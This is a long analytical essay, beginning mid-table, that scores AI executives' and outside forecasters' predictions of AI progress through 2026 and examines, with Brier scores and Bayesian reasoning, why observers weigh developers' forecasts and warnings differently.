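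| Altman, January 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | None, and no date | Unscorable |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that works as a mid-level engineer, "probably in 2025" | AI can fill such a job at Meta; Zuckerberg | Probably missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | 90% of code merged at Anthropic by September 2025; Redwood Research | Missed: about 50% |
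| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in 12 months | None for "may" | Unscorable |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | AI can do AI research or most remote work without people by July 2027; Redwood Research | Open, not met by early December 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | AI does well-defined research tasks that take people a few days; OpenAI | Met, by OpenAI's own judgment |
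| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes good high-school essays by 2026 | High grades in a history class; no agreed judge | Too late: about 2023 |
| Contest forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022 | Best published score | Too low: 50.3% |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | A gold-medal score | Too low: it happened in July 2025 |
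| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 14% on a coding benchmark | Best score | Too low: 33%, perhaps on other problems |
| Redwood Research, November 2025 | Time horizons of 16 hours (50% success) and 3 hours (80%) by end of 2026 | METR's measurements | Too low: reached early in 2026 |

These are well-known predictions, not a random sample, so they can't show how accurate any one person usually is.

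### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He did not say whose code he meant. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he was not predicting that 90% of them would lose their jobs.

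Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code. It uses the interpretation most favourable to him, which counts only code at Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, AI was writing around half of the code merged there, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% if it included all single-use scripts. These estimates are based partly on private conversations with employees.

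Amodei's own account was less clear. In September 2025 he put the share of code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". A few weeks later he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, he said it was on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported his first statement to Benioff.

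In May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, Anthropic's figure was over 80%. Amodei was right that the change would be rapid, but it took more than twice the six months he allowed. Redwood Research's guess of nine to 15 months was closer.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was much further off. After the deadline, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into finished products. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but even double the 40% estimate would fall short of 90%.

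Amodei's second claim, that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within 12 months, can't be scored. It came true for some people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that, as of January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. But the head of a coding tool is likely to be among the first to stop writing code by hand.

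### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In the same month Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. On its website it said that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027" and that they would have four properties:

- Intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
- The ability to use every digital interface that a person doing computer work can use.
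- The ability to work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed.
- The ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The document Anthropic (2025) submitted is more cautious about the date than its website, saying that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also states without hedging that powerful AI will be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was 70–80% confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or maybe four years. Anthropic and its chief executive therefore gave four versions of the forecast in one month. If the predicted systems don't arrive, the website's version will be proved wrong in 2027 and two others in early 2029, but the "could"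 version can't be proved wrong because it only claims a possibility.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) turned the website's version of the forecast into tests. Powerful AI should be able to advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people now do. It should also be able to do almost all the remote scientific work of most companies in the relevant fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

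The essay also described what 2026 would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. Its timeline compressed the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length. In March 2026, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person a day, and in June, tasks that take two weeks. By September, it would usually complete tasks that take many months, and engineers would be about five times as productive. By December, it would do all research engineering.

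Progress on everyday work seems well behind this path. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. These agents are from a different company, and research may be harder than engineering, but the tasks are far shorter than the months-long ones in the September milestone. On 30 November, Amodei himself wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people.

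Progress was much closer to the fast path on work that software can check. Redwood Research's milestones included AI usually being able to build very large, easily checked programs from scratch by October or November 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from 2026, Redwood Research reported that AI could already often complete such projects. The essay's author, one of the forecast's best-informed critics, had also underestimated AI, and raised the estimated chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

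Anthropic may also be closer to the September milestone on productivity than the task results suggest. Redwood Research estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 60% faster. By Redwood's estimate, engineers would have to be more than five times as productive to produce that speed-up. But AI also helps with research outside engineering, so the engineering gain could be much smaller.

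Results against the Nobel Prize standard are also mixed. Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, reports that Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. If the result holds up, it meets the mathematical part of the standard. But Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, on which Anthropic based its definition, also describes powerful AI as able to write extremely good novels, and Mowshowitz calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing in the same newsletter.

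Anthropic's staff were divided on whether Claude would make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, a much easier standard than matching Nobel prizewinners across most disciplines. In October, Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reported that 58% of them expected such a discovery.

Anthropic has delayed its next model, which makes the forecast less likely to come true on time. Pretraining will now start in January at the earliest, according to Freedom Bunker, and if it takes three months, the model can't be ready before April. Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases, which makes the forecast harder to judge, because an unreleased model could pass Redwood Research's tests without outsiders knowing. The delay is six weeks, so it could excuse missing the date by a few weeks, but not by a year.

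The submission's electricity forecast also looks too high. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require networked clusters drawing about five gigawatts. The largest AI data centre in September 2026 drew less than one gigawatt. A company could reach five gigawatts by linking sites, but it would need at least five of that size.

### Agents, engineers and interns

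In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. OpenAI and its rivals started selling agents in 2025, and programmers used them widely. Whether agents had joined the workforce depends on what a worker must be able to do, but Karpathy's criticisms of agents that October imply that they had not.

Zuckerberg made a more specific prediction. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan, also in January 2025, that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could effectively work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he admitted that agents had developed more slowly than he expected. Executives rarely say this about their own forecasts, and his admission makes the result easier to judge than Altman's.

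Musk has repeatedly pushed back his predicted date for AGI. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous website, lists him as predicting AGI by 2025 and, in November 2024, AGI by 2026. In January 2026 he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. His date became one to two years later over about two years, so AGI was still almost as far away by his own forecasts. His earlier dates give little reason to think he is right about 2027, though he could be.

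OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its target of building an AI research intern, which is the clearest success that a company claims. By OpenAI's definition, the intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

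Human interns need help too, so this doesn't prove OpenAI wrong. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on how much help the system may receive. OpenAI probably met its target if the system only has to complete some tasks lasting days, under supervision. But if it has to complete most of those tasks alone, its 46% success rate on much shorter ones suggests that OpenAI fell short. No outside judge has settled which interpretation is right.

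### Forecasts that were too low

People outside the companies have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. In 2023 GPT-4 earned the top grade on an American high-school history exam that includes essays.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest that paid forecasters for accurate predictions. They predicted less than a year ahead that the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems, would be 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%, by Google's model Minerva.

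In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The institute's newer expert panel made a similar mistake. It forecast a score of 14% on a coding benchmark, and a model later scored 33%. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, so part of the gap could come from easier questions.

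Sceptics among AI developers have also been wrong. In 2022 LeCun, then at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. A year later, GPT-4 could correctly answer what happens to the object. LeCun's example turned out to be wrong, but he may still be right that text alone can't teach a model enough about the physical world.

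Redwood Research forecast that METR would measure a 16-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in tests from March. The forecast was too low because it extended METR's trend at roughly the old rate.

### What the Brier score measures

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error:

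(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.01.

Under this formula, where lower scores are better, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.33. The formula penalises excessive caution as heavily as excessive confidence. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, both worse than the 0.81 a forecaster would get for giving 90% to an event that didn't happen.

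A score for one event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a good forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events should expect about one of them not to happen. It takes dozens of resolved forecasts to judge someone's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Most executives' claims can't be scored directly because they include no probability. Amodei said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about AI writing code. Redwood Research interpreted this as about a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. If he meant 90%, the score would be 0.81, so the result depends mainly on the judge's guess at the probability he meant.

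He is one of the few leaders who have given a probability, putting 70–80% on Nobel-level models. Taken as 75%, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. But his timeframe of "two years, three years, maybe four" puts the deadline anywhere from March 2027 to March 2029. The other leaders who gave probabilities, such as Clark and Legg, chose dates that have not yet passed.

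### Whether the errors follow a pattern

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately, but the other benchmark forecasts in the table were poor and underestimated progress. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to take over people's work too soon. The table therefore doesn't clearly support the view that people predict benchmarks better than economic effects.

The difference between the benchmark forecasts and the predictions about work may come from who made them. Most of the benchmark forecasts came from outsiders, while the predictions about work came from executives. Executives may be more optimistic about everything, or everyone may overestimate how quickly good test results lead to useful work. Telling these explanations apart would require published benchmark forecasts from executives and dated forecasts about jobs from outsiders.

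Revenue is an exception, as Anthropic's grew far faster in early 2026 than the company had planned. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars within five years. The only evidence for that forecast is his recollection, but OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $6 billion in 2024. Executives may therefore underestimate how much customers will pay for AI's help even when they overestimate how soon it can do a job unaided.

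Of the developers' predictions in the table that have a result, three overestimated how fast AI would progress and two came true, one of them only by the company's own judgment. All five forecasts from outside researchers and forecasters underestimated progress. But those five are among the best-known surprises in the field, and some outsiders have overestimated progress. For example, Redwood Research estimated that actual capabilities in October 2025 were about four months behind the AI 2027 scenario.

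Forecasts of early dates also look worse than forecasts of late ones because their deadlines pass first. Suppose one person predicts AGI in 2025 and another predicts it in 2045. By 2026 the first is wrong, while the second has 19 years left and might turn out to be further from the true date. Inhumain concludes from its scorecard that people who predict rapid progress to AGI have consistently been wrong. In early 2026 the scorecard could hardly have shown anything else, because only the forecasts with the shortest deadlines had expired.

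### Selective memory and shifting definitions

A scorecard's rules can bias its results. Inhumain does not penalise "cautious underestimates" unless they were clearly wrong in direction, so it would mark Musk down for being a year early but might not penalise a sceptic for being ten years late. It counts Altman as wrong for saying AGI "could be" achieved by 2025, though it describes his language as equivocal. It also gives Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 50% accuracy for one partly correct prediction, but gives the AI critic Gary Marcus no percentage for two.

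Forecasters can be equally generous when judging their own predictions. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the period covered by the prediction about code. AI would have counted as on schedule even if it had not written 90% of the code until 2027.

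Vague dates let people make the same promise again. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, published in early 2025, argues that "a few years" is close enough to excite people and far enough away for most of them to forget the prediction. It quotes Hassabis saying AGI is "probably a handful of years away" and Amodei expecting models to be better than people at almost everything in two or three years. Amodei's prediction has a deadline of January 2028, though people could still disagree about what counts as "almost everything".

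Amodei's expected date for powerful AI has slipped by about 11 months. In March 2025, the middle of Anthropic's range was about 22 months away, or January 2027. In June 2026, he said one to two years, which puts the middle at December 2027. If powerful AI arrives in late 2027, it will match the newer forecast but come about a year later than the older one implied.

The definition of powerful AI has changed too. In 2025 it had to match Nobel Prize winners in "most disciplines". Anthropic's 2026 draft prospectus widened this to "nearly all cognitive domains". A model that is brilliant at mathematics but writes poorly would more clearly fall short of the newer standard.

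The standard for AGI has more often become easier to meet. Many chief executives have suggested that AGI already exists, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (December 2026). Several missed forecasts would count as correct under their definition, but Musk's 2024 prediction would still be wrong because he specified AI smarter than the smartest human.

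## Why observers draw different conclusions from what developers expect

People can draw very different conclusions from the same forecast by Amodei or Pachocki, partly because past predictions have been wrong in both directions. Executives expected AI to do people's jobs sooner than it has, while outsiders expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Some observers distrust the speaker's motives. Others think the speaker is sincere but badly placed to judge, or they mean something different by the same words. Developers probably do expect rapid progress, and the better objections are about whether their evidence supports that expectation.

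### Money and attention

Frontier developers depend on investors, who pay for growth. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year", which means they have to manage investors' expectations.

In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (October 2026), Gary Marcus wrote that price wars with Chinese models and a $20 billion cut in OpenAI's revenue forecast made the valuations frontier labs were seeking hard to justify. A month later, in *the great Generative AI unraveling*, he added that Anthropic had reportedly spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models, and that in many studies businesses get no return from AI. If today's models can't justify the price of the shares, executives have a strong reason to promise better ones. But Marcus allows that the models may be improving, just not fast enough to repay the investment,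 so a reader can accept his financial case and still expect capabilities to keep rising.

Developers can also have a financial motive for pessimism about scaling. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor noted that Sutskever had begun to question scaling. They suggested that he did so because he now ran a company with much less capital than its rivals and had to convince investors that it could still compete. The blogger jsr6720 quotes this explanation with approval in *ai hype machine*. If a financial motive can explain both a forecast that scaling will continue and a forecast that it won't, we can't use it to tell which forecast is wrong.

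People with a financial stake in AI also disagree about its dangers. According to Sowetan's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026), Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% and said the industry needs no new regulation. Zuckerberg said competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. Neither man doubts that AI will improve. Nearly everyone who sells AI or chips gains by predicting progress, but only some of them issue warnings, so a listener has more reason to discount the predictions than the warnings.

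The Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. But market forces come from companies, which have vested interests of their own. Observers have interests too, since Gong's institute has a stake in China's AI industry, Marcus sells newsletter subscriptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their view of AI into a book. These interests are a reason to check what each side claims. Gong also proposed requiring companies to report AI incidents, which would make some of that checking possible.

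### Who chooses to work on AI

People who expect AI to stall have little reason to build a career at a frontier company. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers expect rapid progress, and 30% of them join such a company, but only 10% of the others do. The companies then employ 150 researchers who expect rapid progress and 50 who don't. A staff survey would show 75% expecting rapid progress, even if nobody had learned anything new after joining.

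Employees may then reinforce one another's views. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers* describes current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic comparing their estimates of the probability of human extinction, some under 10% and some over 50%. It calls them a "very, very strange niche community" with no basis for such numbers. Marcus adds that most insiders who expect a catastrophe know little about the fields where they imagine it starting.

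This exchange followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies. According to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone this decade. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, replied that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change.

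Delangue's comparison is a stronger argument against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of capability, because people who train models learn a lot about how quickly models are improving but little about pandemics or war. Marcus, too, thinks Coxon exaggerates how soon the danger will come, but he finds Coxon's account of how people at the two companies think plausible. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

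Selection can explain what people believed when they joined, but not why they later changed their minds, as most of METR's team did about Anthropic's pace. However, METR's staff had also chosen to work on the risks of advanced AI. A stronger test would be to give a sceptic such as Naam or Narayanan the same access and see whether he changed his mind.

### Unreleased models

Insiders use models that the public hasn't seen. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do, so insiders would see more even with the same model. Companies also have reasons to keep their best research models to themselves. Field and colleagues' interviewees cited protecting a competitive advantage in 12 interviews and a shortage of computing power in ten. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing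 power might accomplish as much as $1 million spent on researchers' salaries.

Mowshowitz argues that outsiders already knew the gist of this private information because people with access had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they saw meant rapid progress. METR's November report therefore changed his views only slightly, and he thinks anyone it surprised should have believed the insiders.

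Early access to models explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. If insiders use models four months ahead of the public's and time horizons double every four months, the models outsiders see have half the time horizon of those insiders use. That difference matters for a forecast about next year, but it can't account for the roughly seven-year gap between Clark's dates and Karpathy's. For inside knowledge to explain a gap that large, insiders would have to know something about what drives progress, such as whether a bottleneck is coming.

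Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Outsiders also have trouble weighing evidence they can't see. The economics blogger Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that deciding how much of METR's report to believe takes "a lot of guesswork and assumption-making".

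Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These roles give him inside access, but they also give outsiders a reason to be wary. In November 2026 he said there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow within four years, and that another ten years of progress was reasonably likely, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon*. Listeners don't have to decide how much to trust him, because they can answer his claim by presenting evidence of a slowdown. Naam tries to do this with figures on research tasks, although they are better evidence against a sudden explosion than for a slowdown.

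### Tasks with checkable answers

Honest, well-informed insiders may still misread the evidence. In September 2026, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads by arguing that people were skipping steps, because handing tasks to AI, or even automating them fully, doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion.

He cites software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to rise sharply once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, he writes, but they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same in research. He thinks people will hand over any work they can specify as a task but will remain the bottleneck, because the work in between is essential and hard to define.

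Narayanan also thinks researchers can see their own productivity rise immediately, but a field's progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If researchers all use similar models, their ideas may become more alike, and the field may slow down even while each of them feels more productive. This would mislead insiders more than anyone, because they use AI the most.

Some evidence from recent models supports the distinction between test results and usefulness. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. He still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

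Christiano replies that machine learning research may turn out to be like mathematics, much as Pachocki has argued about pretraining. He argues that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than mathematicians had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" and needs more computing power, but companies are also putting much more money and effort into automating it. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, similarly argues that AI research contains many overlooked improvements that a very persistent worker could find.

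Narayanan has also argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance, an idea he debates with METR's Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* For example, developers of an agent that books travel need to see it fail under real conditions to learn from its mistakes, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. This limit applies more to products than to pretraining research, which a company can do without customers.

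Benjamin Todd looks for evidence that is hard to fake. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, he distrusted the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees reported, and thought the true gain would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2. He prefers to look at revenue, because customers have no reason to overstate how useful a developer's models are. By his count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

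Todd points out that part of that acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. If one company has revenue of 20 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 5 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 25 to 120 to 745 over two years. Its annual growth rises from 4.8-fold to 6.2-fold, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Revenue is still better evidence than staff surveys that models are useful, but it doesn't measure how fast the models are improving.

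Naam remains sceptical of a runaway loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

### Different meanings of AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the developers' forecasts than their reputation suggests. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expects AI to transform work over decades, because so much has to go right before a better model changes the economy. In another essay, listed in *At a glance*, he and Kapoor argue that AGI is not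 a milestone because no level of capability will have sudden effects.

The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on capabilities levelling off. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cautions readers who adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may not quite understand it. A developer who says AGI will arrive in 2028 and a critic who says nothing sudden will happen that year could both be right.

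Governments can also draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast date for AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese and American ideas of AGI differ fundamentally, according to *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Americans tend to see a winner-take-all race, while Beijing assumes that even if the United States gets there first, Chinese companies will soon catch up, as they did with smartphones and electric cars. An American official who hears "AGI by 2028" may therefore think a six-month lead would determine which country stays ahead for the rest of the century, while a Chinese official may see the same lead as a head start in selling a product.

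In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith writes that AI in 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027.

### How much a statement should change a listener's mind

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that the speaker would be less likely to take if the claim were false. Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. Let p be a listener's belief that a company really expects rapid progress, a the chance that the company would make some statement if it does expect it, and b the chance that it would make the same statement if it doesn't. After hearing the statement, the listener should believe it with probability

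pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table applies this formula to listeners who start at 10%, 50% and 90%. "Damaging evidence" means any evidence that would hurt the company if revealed, such as a trade secret. The percentages for a and b are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What the company does | If it expects progress (a) | If it does not (b) | 10% becomes | 50% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
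| Predicts rapid progress | 95% | 80% | 12% | 54% | 91% |
| Declines to predict it | 5% | 20% | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| Publishes damaging evidence | 30% | 5% | 40% | 86% | 98% |

A prediction that a company would almost certainly have made anyway barely changes anyone's mind. It would take about ten independent predictions of this kind to change a listener's mind as much as one piece of damaging evidence. A company that stops predicting progress tells listeners much more than one that continues, because such predictions help it raise money.

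Listeners who reason correctly can still end up far apart. The same damaging disclosure can move one listener from 10% to 40% and another from 90% to 98%. They may accuse each other of ignoring the evidence even though both have taken full account of it.

The table also covers only what the company believes, and the company may be wrong. Suppose rapid progress happens 70% of the time when a company expects it and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A listener who gives even odds that the company expects rapid progress initially puts the chance of rapid progress at 55%. The easily made prediction raises that to 56%, and the damaging evidence raises it to 66%. Even certainty that the company is sincere would raise it only to 70%.

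### Warnings and disclosures in 2026

Calls to slow down appear to go against a developer's financial interest, because a slower company earns less from its next model. Critics reply that a warning can also advertise a product, shape regulation or hold back rivals. This objection is stronger in some cases than in others.

The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the American housing crash of 2008, called the September appeals "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* He argues that warning the world that a technology threatens humanity is also a way to tell investors how powerful it is. The appeals took little effort, and Musk's was three words long. But Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Burry also counts Altman's decision not to sell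 shares in 2026 as part of the sales pitch. If selling shares and keeping them are both signs of hype, no decision about shares could count against his theory.

Restricting a product raises similar doubts. When Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", or an excuse for a shortage of computing power. METR's tests soon confirmed that the model was unusually capable, which gave the warning some basis. But Anthropic was also short of chips, so it may have given up little by restricting access.

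The charge that Anthropic wants to shape regulation is well supported, and a company gives up less by asking for rules if it helps to write them. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and Mowshowitz describes it as weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

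David Sacks, formerly the White House's head of AI policy, suggests a different motive. NOWnews reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were purely altruistic, since they would face enormous liability if their products caused a destructive cyberattack. He may be right, but he assumes that the products could cause such an attack, which supports what the companies say about their models' capabilities.

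*Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), published in Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese state, presents the appeals as part of an effort to contain China. It notes that Anthropic has lobbied for tighter chip export controls and given $40 million to a group that supports them. Export controls do Anthropic little harm and its Chinese rivals a great deal, so its support for them is almost no evidence of how fast it expects AI to improve. A limit on the most capable models, by contrast, would restrict the leading developers first and let the others catch up.

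Anthropic's delay of its next model takes staff away from improving capabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from that work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. He announced the delay 11 days after a share offering that raised $81.3 billion, too late to raise the price investors paid. The timing makes the advertising explanation less convincing, though a high share price still helps the company.

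But a company that expected little from its next model would have lost less from the delay, as it would have from the year's other pauses. So unless other evidence shows that Anthropic expects a strong model, the delay is not evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

OpenAI's publication of its training losses is harder to imitate, because a company whose losses had stopped falling could not have published such a curve without falsifying the data. Developers normally treat these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics*, and Pachocki acknowledged that releasing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz accepts that the release put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said at the time that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic, which published its own curve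 12 days later.

The curve is also advertising for OpenAI, because it ends with a steep improvement and an unreleased model that does even better. But OpenAI included almost three years in which the curve was flat, which a company that only wanted publicity would have left out. Of the cases here, this one is the closest to the damaging evidence in the table.

### Why many voices may be few pieces of evidence

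When 1,386 employees of AI companies sign a statement, it is tempting to treat them as 1,386 witnesses. They would count as that many only if each had made up their mind independently. If n people's estimates each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The group is therefore as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the signatures are worth

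1,386 / (1 + 1,385 × 0.2) ≈ 5

independent opinions. No number of extra signatures could raise the total above 1/0.2, which is also five. The first ten people are already worth 3.6, so the other 1,376 add only about 1.4.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.05 the signatures would be worth about 20 opinions, and at 0.5 only two. Counting each signature as an estimate is also generous, since the statement gives no date or probability. But opinions in the industry are probably correlated, because its researchers read the same papers, use the same models and extend the same METR chart. Their opinions can also change together quickly. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor write that the industry's prevailing belief that scaling would continue shifted within about a month in late 2024, after three news reports.

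If everyone changes their mind because of the same good evidence, they should agree. A crowd's judgment is less valuable when its members share an error, for example if they all rely on a benchmark that overstates what models can do.

Sceptics' opinions are also correlated. Smith notes that Theo Jaffee, another writer, echoed Naam's arguments and, like Naam, cited OpenAI's data. Reading both therefore provides only a little more evidence than reading one.

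Asking a different group helps much more than asking more people in the same one. Suppose the errors of company researchers are unrelated to those of university researchers, but the correlation within each group is still 0.2. Ten people from each group would be worth about seven independent opinions, which is more than all 1,386 signatures are worth. In practice the two groups share some errors, so the advantage would be smaller.

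### Disagreements about honesty, evidence and definitions

Burry and Sacks complain about developers' motives, so they might largely stop objecting if they believed the developers were sincere. The remedy for a disagreement about honesty is to make claims easier to check and false ones risky to make. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the parts of METR's report that the public can't read.

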